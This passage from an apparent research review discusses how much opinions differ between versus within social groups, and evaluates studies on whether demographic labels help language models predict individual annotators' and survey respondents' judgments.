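| More and less educated people | 63% | 75% | 72% | 59% |
| Men and women | 61% | 69% | 69% | 61% |

Small differences add up in these data. Using all the questions raises the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over using the best single answer. For liberals and conservatives, the 81% success rate corresponds to a between-group share of about 44% for the combined score, compared with about 18% for the best single answer. For men and women, the share rises from about 5% to 20%.

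But the data look much more like the correlated case than the independent one. If answers were independent, ten of them would separate liberals from conservatives about as well as all 83 actually do, or better, and the remaining questions would improve the result further. Four of the ten answers that best separate the two groups, for instance, are about whether a woman should be able to get an abortion in particular circumstances, and once we know someone's answer to one of these, the others add little.

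Several features of the study affect these rates. The comparison by ideology leaves out moderates, and the comparison by income leaves out the middle half of the population, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. The survey also puts many questions to only two-thirds of respondents. Bertrand and Kamenica filled each gap with an answer based on how the respondent's own group had responded. These filled-in answers preserve the differences between groups but are unrelated to the respondent's other answers, so they make answers to different questions look more independent of each other than they are. On the other hand, the samples were small, with only 228 people for race, and the methods might do better with more data.

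Some of the questions are also about behaviour rather than values. The best single clue to a person's sex was whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year, and the best clue to income was whether they had voted. The last column of the table, which covers marriage, sex and abortion, is closer to a measure of moral disagreement. Ideology is still fairly easy to guess from people's answers on these topics, but guesses about race are barely better than chance.

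The success rate for ideology rose from 69% in 1976 to 81% in 2016. *The Cultural Divide*, by Desmet and Wacziarg, found less change in the same survey, partly because it measured each question separately and averaged over eleven groupings. Combining the questions cannot explain the whole rise, since the success rate using only the best single answer also rose, from 66% to 71%.

### Why national averages are precise

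Averaging over people works in the same way as adding up questions. Suppose that 5% of the variation in some value lies between countries and that a survey asks 1,000 people in each. If the total variance is 100, the variance between countries is 5 and the variance within them is 95. Chance differences in who takes part add only 95 ÷ 1,000 = 0.095 to the variance of the national averages. The reliability of the averages, meaning the proportion of their variance that reflects real differences between countries, is

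5 ÷ (5 + 0.095) = 0.98

The reliability of the national averages would be 0.51 with 20 people per country and 0.05 with one. With enough people, national averages can be very precise even when compatriots disagree widely. A second survey would then rank the countries in nearly the same order, but we would still learn little about a person's views from knowing their country.

A country's average can be highly reliable and still be wrong, because this calculation counts any bias that shifts the whole country's answers, such as a harshly worded translation, as a real difference.

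### Culture as something outside individuals

Fischer and Schwartz found that people in the same country share few values beyond those that nearly everyone holds. This was awkward for Schwartz, who had spent years comparing national cultures by their average values. In 2014 he replied that culture is a normative system outside individuals, rather than a set of values they share. He argued that this system influences people and that researchers can observe it only through its effects. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) quotes his description of culture as a "latent, hypothetical construct".

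On this view, each person is like one item in a test. The answer to a single arithmetic problem depends on many things besides mathematical ability, so answers to any two problems may be only weakly correlated, but the total over many problems measures ability well. Similarly, a Swede's values depend on temperament, family and work as well as on Swedish culture, and averaging over 1,000 Swedes removes most of these personal influences. Disagreement among Swedes would then be no more evidence against a Swedish culture than a few odd answers are against mathematical ability.

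*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* objects that researchers discard test items that do not correlate with one another, but do not check whether the answers of people in the same country correlate. In Schwartz's own theory some values conflict, so people who care most about excitement should care least about tradition, conformity and security. If half of a country's people are like this and the other half are the opposite, the country's average shows no strong preferences, even though everyone has them. The paper proposes sorting people into ten types by how they rank their values, and describing each country by how common each type is.

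This is a good objection to using the average to describe a typical citizen. It is weaker against Schwartz's claim that the average measures something about the country, because a large enough sample makes up for a low correlation between people. In the calculation above, a correlation of only 0.05 was enough.

It is harder for Schwartz to show what the averages measure. They would also differ reliably if one country had older or better-educated people than another. Schwartz found that the averages correlate with national conditions such as democracy, income and household size, and took this as support for his theory that culture is a normative system outside individuals. But we would expect similar correlations if culture consisted of shared values, or if living conditions shaped each person's values directly. A better test would compare people who have the same personal values but live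 in different countries. If the normative system matters, they should still behave differently.

The low between-country share is strong evidence against the view that culture is a set of shared values, at least for most values. The low share is compatible with Schwartz's view, but a weakness of his theory is that it is unclear how much disagreement within a country would count against it.

### Regions that cluster by country

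In 2012, Minkov and Hofstede grouped regions with similar average values and found that regions of the same country often ended up together, according to Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*. Minkov and Hofstede concluded that national cultures are fairly homogeneous and that the country is still a sensible unit of analysis.

The result supports the second conclusion better than the first. As Magun and colleagues point out, Minkov and Hofstede compared regional averages and did not look at differences between individuals. Suppose that 5% of the variation in a value lies between countries, 1% between regions of the same country and 94% between individuals in the same region. With 200 people per region, the individual part shrinks to 94 ÷ 200 = 0.47, and the between-country share of the variation in regional averages is

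5 ÷ (5 + 1 + 0.47) = 77%

Regions would then cluster strongly by country, even though two people from the same country are hardly more alike than two people from different countries. The clusters still show that averages change more at national borders than at regional ones.

Magun and colleagues also dispute a claim by the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, who wrote in 2010 that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun and Rudnev had earlier found otherwise for Schwartz's values in Europe, where the spread within countries is large compared with the distances between their averages. In the new study, Magun and colleagues sorted 61,299 people in 33 European countries into six classes according to their whole pattern of values. Every country had people in all six classes, but in different proportions. The largest class, with 38% of people,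 had the weakest preferences for some values over others.

### Extreme views and narrow majorities

A small difference between two groups' averages can greatly change how many people in each group hold extreme views. Suppose that two groups differ by d = 0.5 in how far they think violence can be justified, and that views in both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Suppose also that people become dangerous two standard deviations above the lower group's average. About 2.3% of the lower group and 6.7% of the higher group are beyond this threshold, so the higher group has nearly three times the share. If the groups are the same size, about three-quarters of the people beyond the threshold belong to the higher group. Yet only about 6% of the variation lies between the groups, and more than 93% of each group are below the threshold.

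Groups can differ in their extremes even if their averages are identical and the between-group share is zero. Suppose one group's standard deviation is 20% larger than the other's. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 4.8% of the more varied group will be above a threshold set two of the other group's standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.3% of the other group. Real opinions often don't follow a bell curve, so estimates of extremes are unreliable.

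Voting can turn a small difference in opinion into opposite laws. If 48% of people in one country and 52% in another support legal abortion, only 0.16% of the variation in opinion lies between the countries. But if each holds a referendum, abortion will be illegal in the first and legal in the second. The same 4-point gap would change nothing if support were 70% and 74%. This is one way that countries' laws and institutions could differ far more than their people do, as Schwartz's view of culture requires. Small differences in values may also affect whether groups live together peacefully, as the link between ethnic differences and civil war suggests.

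### What averages hide

Hanel, Maio and Manstead argue, by contrast, that researchers who report only averages and significance tests make groups look more different than they are, and their experiment with graphs supports this. The examples of violence and abortion could mislead in the same way, because "three times as many extremists" suggests two very different groups, although the two distributions overlap by 80%.

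But Edwards's argument also applies to overlap. With 100 independent questions and d = 0.3 on each, the groups overlap by 88% on each question but by only 13% on the total score. Hanel and colleagues compared groups on one variable at a time, so they could have missed a difference like this. The American data suggest that the effect is real but limited. The success rates imply that men and women overlap by about 62% on the score that combines all the questions, and liberals and conservatives by about 38%.

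So no single number can describe how different two groups are. The table shows what each summary measures, using two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with d = 0.3 on every question and a correlation of 0.1 between answers.

| What we want to know | Summary to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the disagreement on one question lies between the groups? | Between-group share | 2% |
| How alike are the two groups' answers to one question? | Overlap | 88% |
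| Can we tell from 100 answers which group someone belongs to? | Percentage of correct guesses | 68% |
| Do the averages really differ, and by how much? | Standardised difference with a margin of error | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| Which group has more people with extreme views? | Percentage beyond a threshold (here two standard deviations above the lower average) | 2.3% and 4.5% |
| Would the groups vote differently? | Percentage in favour (here with 45% in the lower group) | 45% and 57% |

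## Does knowing a person's group help a model predict their judgments?

Knowing a person's group usually does little to help a model predict their judgments, and it often makes the predictions worse. If a group label explains 5% of the variation in answers to a question, a model that uses the label perfectly reduces its typical error by only about 2.5%. Language models often do worse than that, because they exaggerate some group differences and get the direction of others wrong. The better results come mostly from models that estimate a group's average or learn from a person's own earlier answers.

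Researchers and companies use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of survey respondents and annotators. To get the views of different people, they often put group labels into the prompt, for example by asking how a 40-year-old Black woman would rate a comment. This is called group conditioning, a term that also covers training a model on people's labels.

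### The most a label can contribute

Suppose we guess the same number, c, for every member of a group whose average answer is m_g. The average squared error is then

average squared error = within-group variance + (c − m_g)²

The best guess is the group's average, which leaves an error equal to the within-group variance. Without the label, the best guess is the overall average, which leaves an error equal to the total variance. The label can therefore reduce the squared error by at most the between-group share. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it falls by at most

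1 − √(1 − between-group share)

which is about half the share when the share is small. The table applies this to some of the shares from earlier sections.

| Label and question | Between-group share | Largest cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, average survey question | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Country, pushing someone off the footbridge | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| All recorded characteristics, toxicity of one comment (Kumar dataset) | 14% | 7% |
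| Party, whether abortion is wrong | 22% | 12% |
| Country, average question on sexuality | 31% | 17% |

This limit holds for any model, however capable, that has no other information about the person. But it assumes the model would get the overall average right without knowing the person's group. If a model's answers are generally too high, anything in the prompt that lowers them will reduce the error, even if it has nothing to do with the group.

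Researchers must calculate the limit separately for each item, because group differences that change direction cancel out when averaged across items. If sex explains 6% of the disagreement about each text, knowing a rater's sex could reduce a model's typical error by about 3%, even if men give higher ratings on half the texts and women on the other half. The model must predict which sex will rate each text higher to get this reduction.

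### When a label does harm

Suppose a group's average differs from the overall average by δ, and the label makes a model shift its answer by s. The squared error for that group, apart from the within-group variance, changes from δ² to (δ − s)². The reduction is

δ² − (δ − s)² = s × (2δ − s)

When the real difference δ is positive, a shift of s helps only if s is between 0 and 2δ. A shift of exactly δ gives the full benefit, and a shift of 1.5δ gives three-quarters of it. A shift of 2δ gives none, so a stereotype that more than doubles the real difference is worse than no label. A shift of 3δ does three times as much harm as a shift of δ does good, and so does a shift of −δ, which is the right size but in the wrong direction.

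A model that adjusts its predictions for a person's group can easily overshoot when groups barely differ. If a label divides people into two equal groups and explains 1% of the variation in a five-point rating with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each group's average is only 0.12 points from the overall average. Shifting a prediction by more than 0.24 points toward the group's average makes predictions worse than no shift. A model that answers in whole numbers must shift by at least one point, which helps only on texts where the group differs by more than half a point.

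When the difference between groups changes direction from text to text, a model also has to predict the direction correctly most of the time. If it always shifts its prediction by the full size of the difference, it must get the direction right on more than 75% of texts to do better than ignoring the group label, because a shift in the wrong direction adds three times as much squared error as a shift in the right direction removes. A model that gets the direction right 60% of the time should shift by a fifth of the real difference, and would get only 4% of the possible benefit.

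Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, looked for such reversals in five datasets. They trained a simple classifier to learn how much each word counts for annotators in each group. For gender, the correlation between the groups' word weights was negative in all five tasks, reaching −0.63 for sentiment. These correlations may exaggerate the conflict. If the classifier also learns a general weight for each word, the weights for men and women measure only how each group differs from that general weight, and these differences tend to have opposite signs even when the groups mostly agree.

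### Early experiments

In their 2023 study of toxicity ratings, Orlikowski and colleagues started with a model that had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators. Each layer learned one person's habits from about 17 of their ratings. The researchers then added layers that all members of a group shared. As a control, they assigned annotators to these shared layers at random.

Adding group layers did not significantly improve predictions for any group. For men, the accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Since the original model already learned from each person's ratings, the result shows only that group labels add little to those ratings. Group labels could still be useful for people whose ratings are unknown.

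Hu and Collier had six large language models predict individual ratings in four datasets, with and without the annotator's recorded characteristics in the prompt. On average, including the characteristics reduced the error by 0.05 to 0.22 points in the three datasets with five-point scales and slightly improved predictions of irony in the fourth. But GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, became slightly less accurate on both toxicity datasets.

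Most of this gain probably did not come from knowledge about groups. Hu and Collier also measured how much of the variation in people's ratings the predictions could explain (R²), which doesn't depend on whether a model's ratings are too high or too low overall. In the Kumar dataset, the average error fell by 0.22 points but R² also fell slightly, so the characteristics must mainly have moved the ratings towards the right general level. In the Sap dataset, one model's R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40, although the characteristics explained only 3% of the variation in that sample.

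Labels helped models more on questions where the labels explained more of the variation in people's answers. Hu and Collier took 21 questions from a 2012 American election survey and gave models one of two sets of personal characteristics, including attitudes. For each question and set of characteristics, they compared a model's R² with that of a linear regression trained on people's real answers. One of the best models, Tulu-2-70b-dpo, captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained.

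That 81% is a share of the explained variation, not of all variation. Characteristics explained about 72% of the variation in the presidential vote, so a model that captured 81% of this would explain roughly 58% of the total. Where the regression explained less than 10%, as it did for most annotation datasets, the model's R² often dropped to zero. A high R² does not rule out stereotyping, because a model that doubled every group difference would make predictions that correlate just as strongly with people's answers.

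### Whom labels help and whom they hurt

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most detailed test of group conditioning. It tests 23 models on 43,402 ratings by 971 annotators of how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are. The models have 4 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Eleven are base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve are instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions, and eleven of these have a matching base model.

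Each model assigned probabilities to the five possible ratings when given no group label, one label or two. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these probabilities with how annotators in the group had rated the same text. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. A drop of 0.01 in the score means the prediction is, on average, another 0.04 points away from the annotators' ratings on the five-point scale.

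Without group labels, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Part of the racial gap arises because fewer Black and Asian annotators rated each text, and the ratings of one or two people are harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the gap shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model.

Adding group labels improved the predictions of 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect for instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but the effect varied by group. Labels moved the models' predictions closer to the judgments of white annotators, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, and further from those of women, Black and Asian annotators, and people with graduate degrees.

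The labels did the most harm on offensiveness, where "Black" lowered the score by 0.074, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and labels for a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. No minority label did harm on politeness. Larger models predicted ratings better overall but gained no more from labels than smaller ones did. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the annotator states their own background, the labels' average effect became negative for all 16 groups in instruction-tuned models but stayed positive for all 16 in base models.

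The next table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows whether the models reproduce real group differences in ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model figure is the difference between the rating shifts caused by the two labels.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus white | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
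| Intimacy, Black minus white | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Politeness, Black minus white | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.011 |

On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models exaggerate the difference between Black and white annotators by half and predict a difference between women and men that does not exist. On politeness, both kinds of model get the racial difference backwards. But stereotypes alone do not explain whose judgments the models predicted less accurately when given a group label. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, and the label raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. This increase is less than double the real difference, so by the rule above the label should have made the predictions more accurate.

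The rule assumes that a model without labels matches the overall human average. If its ratings are too high by b, the distance to the group's average is δ − b instead of δ, so the label helps only if s is between 0 and 2(δ − b). For Black annotators and offensiveness, the label makes predictions worse once b exceeds 0.012. Instruction-tuned models were probably at least that far above the human average, since their predictions got worse almost in proportion to how much a label raised their offensiveness ratings (a correlation of −0.93).

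Politeness shows the opposite case. Without labels, the models gave an average rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people, so b was −0.20. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, but the label "Asian" raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.029. That shift is in the wrong direction for the group, yet it moved the models towards Asian annotators' actual ratings. Only 5 of 11 labels shifted politeness ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference. (The rule is only a rough guide here, because it uses averages over many texts while the score compares whole distributions.)

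The same caution applies to the base models' gains. These models' offensiveness ratings started too high, and nearly every label lowered them, so even a wrong label might have improved accuracy. Testing each model with a randomly chosen label, like the random groups in the 2023 toxicity study, would show how much of the gain depends on the right label. The matched pairs are still good evidence that instruction tuning changes how labels affect a model's ratings, and Occhipinti and colleagues consider the tuning a possible cause of the uneven effects.

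### More labels and better models

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of the demographic labels in their five datasets on five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Four of the five models predicted toxicity best with one to three labels. The best of these models' agreement with annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no labels, and adding race lowered one model's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

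No model did best with the full set of labels on any task. This is partly because there is only one full set, while eight labels give 92 combinations of one to three labels, and the best of 92 results will be high by chance. But most models predicted toxicity significantly worse with the full set than with the best combination, and picking the best of 92 results is unlikely to explain that on its own.

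Labels that strongly predicted human ratings did not reliably improve a model's predictions. None of the 25 correlations between how well a label predicted ratings and how much it improved the model's predictions was significant, though each was based on only five to nine labels. This does not contradict the pattern Hu and Collier found, because they compared questions on which labels explained anything from almost none to most of the variation.

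Results are similar for survey answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as individual Americans, with and without eight labels describing each person. The labels did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. They made little difference on most questions but caused large errors on a few, and for small groups.

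In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models, including stronger ones up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the models at best tied with the table. On 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

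All four models made group labels matter too much. A person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. That comparison alone does not prove that the models exaggerate the gap between groups. If a model gives nearly the same answer for every conservative, politics will explain a large share of the variation even when the gap between conservatives and liberals is realistic.

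But Chen and colleagues also found that the models widened the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. By the rule above, doubling a gap cancels the benefit of the label. Quadrupling it raises the squared error by eight times the between-group share, which is 40% if the share is 5%. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. They may have learned more about how groups differ without learning how small most of the differences are.

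### Learning about groups or about people

Training a model on real ratings should teach it how large the differences between groups are. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B using 147,297 ratings from five datasets. They gave the model each annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), their identification number, both, or neither.

The four labels improved the model's predictions of how annotators it had already seen would rate new texts. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the labels to the number made no further difference. For new annotators, the labels brought almost no gain. The improvement for annotators the model had already seen came mainly from those whose combination of labels was unique, so the model was using the labels to identify individuals.

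The model may still have learned something about groups. In the offensiveness data, demographic characteristics explain about 4% of the disagreement about the same text, and using them perfectly would reduce the typical error by only 2%, which is hard to detect. The experiment shows that a fair test of group labels must use people whose ratings the model has not seen.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive result for a trained model, though it does not fully meet that standard. The model consists of several small networks, and for each rating it selects two or three of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic labels. On the Kumar toxicity data, it was more accurate than all competing models for every demographic group. It also predicted ratings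 of offensiveness well, but not ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographic labels predict little.

We would expect that pattern if the labels were helping, but the model also learns each annotator's individual habits. In four of the five datasets, 85–92% of the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so knowledge of individuals could explain much of the model's success. Only 40% did in the toxicity dataset, which makes that result more convincing.

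### Predicting a group's average

The limit on individual predictions does not apply to predictions of a group's average, because differences among members cancel out. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), Amin, Tian and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

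This is useful when recruiting more people is impossible, but it is not very precise. If a group is evenly divided on whether a comment is toxic, the average of four members' yes/no answers has a typical error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. That is enough to tell an obviously toxic comment from a harmless one, but probably larger than most differences between men and women. Letting a model reason before it answers can also make its estimate worse. Amin and colleagues found that models then tended to judge for themselves whether the comment was toxic instead of estimating how many people would say so.

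A model can estimate a group's average rating fairly well by predicting how toxic most people would find a comment. Predicting how two groups' ratings of each comment differ is a harder test of what the model has learned about the groups. When Amin and colleagues tested this for men and non-binary people, human participants who estimated the groups' views did significantly better than most of the models. In a separate dataset of chatbot conversations, one model's errors were larger for more specific groups and generally larger for racial minorities.

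## How can a model represent disagreement within a group?

A model can represent disagreement within a group by giving different answers in the same proportions as the members do, or by using information about individual members. Models that receive only group labels usually give too narrow a range of answers. Giving a model people's interviews or earlier answers reduces this problem and improves predictions of individuals, but this information costs more to collect and reveals more about them. Group labels remain useful for estimating what a population thinks and for noticing when a majority outvotes a minority.

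### Three aims

Suppose that 60% of a religious community find a certain joke about their faith offensive and 40% do not. Someone could use a model for three aims:

- to predict whether one particular member finds the joke offensive
- to reproduce the spread of answers in the community
- to choose one answer for the whole community, for instance when a website must decide whether to remove the joke.

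Suppose 60% of a community would call something offensive and 40% would not. A model that always answers "offensive" is right about 60% of individuals, and no model can do better if it knows only which community they belong to. But it never gives the answer of the other 40%, and its answer never varies between runs, even though two random members disagree 48% of the time. A model that answers "offensive" at random 60% of the time reproduces the community's split exactly, but it is right about only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of individuals.

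If a model always gives the majority answer, its full set of answers matches fewer members as the number of questions grows. For example, if a community divides 60 to 40 on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of members hold the majority view on all ten.

These aims also conflict in real surveys. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that these prompt changes can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic. On one question, models put 56–86% of respondents in the middle category, which only 38% of people chose.

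### Do models narrow the spread?

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent diverse moral values or average across them. Six models answered a 36-item questionnaire on moral foundations, 50 times for each of 19 countries or cultures. For each item, Münker tested whether the answers differed between countries by more than chance. The answers differed on 34 items for Qwen 2.5 7B, 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 2 for Mistral 7B. With this many answers, a non-significant result means that country explained less than about 3% of the variation in the model's answers to that item.

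Münker concludes that models homogenise moral diversity, but most of this evidence concerns differences between countries. It is weaker evidence about disagreement within them, because the 50 answers for each country came from repeating one prompt and did not represent 50 different people. Llama 3.3 70B's answers do suggest too little variation within countries, since they were so uniform on several items that Münker could not calculate the test. Qwen's 34 significant items are ambiguous, because either wide gaps between countries or very uniform answers within them could produce that result.

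*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with people more directly. The researchers recruited 3,200 participants and asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Four models from 2023 answered the questions as members of 16 groups, with 100 answers per group and question. Every model's answers were less varied than those of real members on nearly all of four measures of diversity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three.

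Making the output more random did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 1.4. At 1.4, the text was incoherent but still less varied than people's answers on three of the four measures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to training that rewards models for producing likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the first stage of training rewards a realistic spread. The penalty in that stage is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If 60% of texts continue with "offensive" and 40% with "fine", the average penalty is 0.67 when the model gives "offensive" a probability of 60%, and 0.98 when it gives 90%. Later training, which teaches models to give answers that people like, is a more likely cause of the narrowing. All four models had gone through some later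 training for conversation, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

Newer tests give conflicting results on whether models make groups too similar or too different. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also found that models often produced very similar output for groups with substantially different opinions. But Chen and colleagues found that political views explained 60–69% of the variation in models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% in people's answers.

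These results can be compatible if models also narrow the spread within groups. Suppose that two equal-sized groups differ by 0.5 points on a scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each. The between-group share is about 4%. If a model makes the groups differ by only 0.2 points but gives nearly the same answer for every member, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the share is 80%. The model understates the differences between groups, but it understates those within groups much more. This cannot fully explain the result for gender roles, because Chen and colleagues' models also widened the gaps between groups.

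### Comparing a model's variation with people's

A fair comparison of people and the model therefore needs the between-group and within-group variance of each, measured on the same questions. The simulated groups must also have the same mix of people as the surveyed groups. If the simulated men are younger than the men in the survey, for example, a difference caused by age can look like an error in how the model represents men.

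The chance that two members of a group give the same answer is a simple measure of spread when answers fall into categories. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) applies this measure to pairs of answers from people of the same sex, age, education and region. In the community that divides 60 to 40 on a question, the chance is 52%, and it should be about the same for the model's answers.

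Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the answers of 1,052 American adults to the General Social Survey. They gave the model either demographic labels or each person's own interview and survey answers. With labels, the simulated answers varied less than people's answers, with a standard deviation 0.70 times as large. The simulated attitudes were also more strongly correlated with political ideology, at 0.57 on average compared with 0.26 among people.

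The table converts these figures into variances by squaring them. The results are rough because the original figures are averages over many questions.

| | People | Simulated from labels | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Share explained by ideology | 7% | 32% | 14% |
| Variance explained by ideology | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Variance among people with the same ideology | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

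With labels alone, the model reproduced about a third of the real disagreement among people with the same ideology and more than doubled the variance due to ideology. Interviews and surveys corrected roughly half of each error. However, the older model GPT-4o showed little narrowing of within-group disagreement when Park and colleagues gave it labels.

A model can also produce the right amount of variation by answering at random. The simulated people will then disagree with one another, but each will also contradict their own earlier answers. To check for this, researchers should ask each simulated person the same question twice, as they would in a retest of real people.

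### Answers, profiles and interviews

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information about a person. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on half of the people in each of six datasets and tested it on the other half. The model received either no information about the person or one of the following: demographic labels, some of the person's earlier answers, or a value profile. A value profile is a short written list of the person's likely values, such as "high tolerance for offensive language", that another language model infers from the earlier answers.

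Park and colleagues made a similar comparison using interviews. An AI system interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. When the model predicted answers to survey questions, the researchers removed those questions from its input.

The table shows how often the model chose a person's actual answer. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

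| Information about the person | US opinion survey, Sorensen and colleagues | General Social Survey, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Demographic labels | 61.0% | 60.4% |
| Paragraph by the person about themselves | – | 59.7% |
| Value profile | 60.3% | – |
| Earlier or other survey answers | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Interview | – | 69.4% |
| Labels and value profile | 62.4% | – |
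| Interview and survey answers | – | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

Labels did well in the first column because they included politics. Ideology alone gave 59.2%, while race gave 52.5% and sex 52.1%. On a hate speech dataset, which is less directly about politics, 18 labels together raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.7%. The model in the first column was also trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues mostly tested models without this training, but even when they trained one this way, labels gave only 62.2%, compared with 75.2% for interviews and surveys.

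Earlier answers were the most informative input in the comparison by Sorensen and colleagues. On the opinion survey, one answer gave 53.9%, eight gave 60.0% and 32 gave 62.3%. Eight answers were almost as useful as all eleven labels.

**Value profiles** kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier answers in each of the four large datasets. Their main advantage is that people can read and correct them. But several sets of values can explain the same answers, so a profile is a guess. For example, someone who objects to few comments may believe strongly in free speech or may not be paying attention.

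**Interviews** made predictions of people's answers much more accurate. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Labels closed about 5% of that gap, interviews 50%, and interviews with surveys 67%. Accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, so a much shorter interview might be enough. Interviews did not help predict what people did with real money in economic games, perhaps because people's descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to such choices.

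The 79.5% is not a strict upper limit. Suppose people give their settled view on a yes/no question 88% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If asked twice, they would give the same answer about 79% of the time, but a model that always predicted their settled view would be right 88% of the time.

**Groups found from people's answers** are a compromise between using familiar labels and modeling each person separately. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 value profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's answers when each person was assigned to one. In a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, two groups kept 60% of the useful information. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language, and the other was more sensitive to harm. With four groups, sex, age, race, education and country were spread almost evenly among them. On the opinion survey,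 by contrast, the groups largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives. Comparing these groups with familiar labels shows whether the labels capture the main disagreement, but assigning a new person to a group still requires some of their answers.

### Learning the habits of individual annotators

Some models learn an annotator's labelling habits during training instead of being given a description of them in a prompt. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content. Most tweets had three or four annotators. For each moral foundation, an annotator could mark a virtue such as care, the opposite vice such as harm, or neither.

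The researchers started with BERT, a fairly small language model, and added a layer with separate settings for each annotator. They then predicted how the same annotators had labelled new tweets. The accuracy score (macro F1) was:

- 62.6 with the text alone
- 66.8 with a personal tendency to use each label more or less often
- 72.8 when the model could also learn how each annotator reacted to different features of the text.

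General tendencies thus account for about 40% of the improvement, and the rest comes from personal reactions to particular kinds of text. The improvement was largest for purity (from 56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (from 69.7 to 74.9). Ren and colleagues did not have the annotators' demographics, so they could show a gain over using the text alone but could not test for one over using group labels.

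Their best model of individuals was worse at predicting the aggregated label for each tweet. To get one answer, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labelled tweets on that topic. Predicting individuals well does not guarantee a good prediction of the aggregated label, though a better way of combining the predictions might work.

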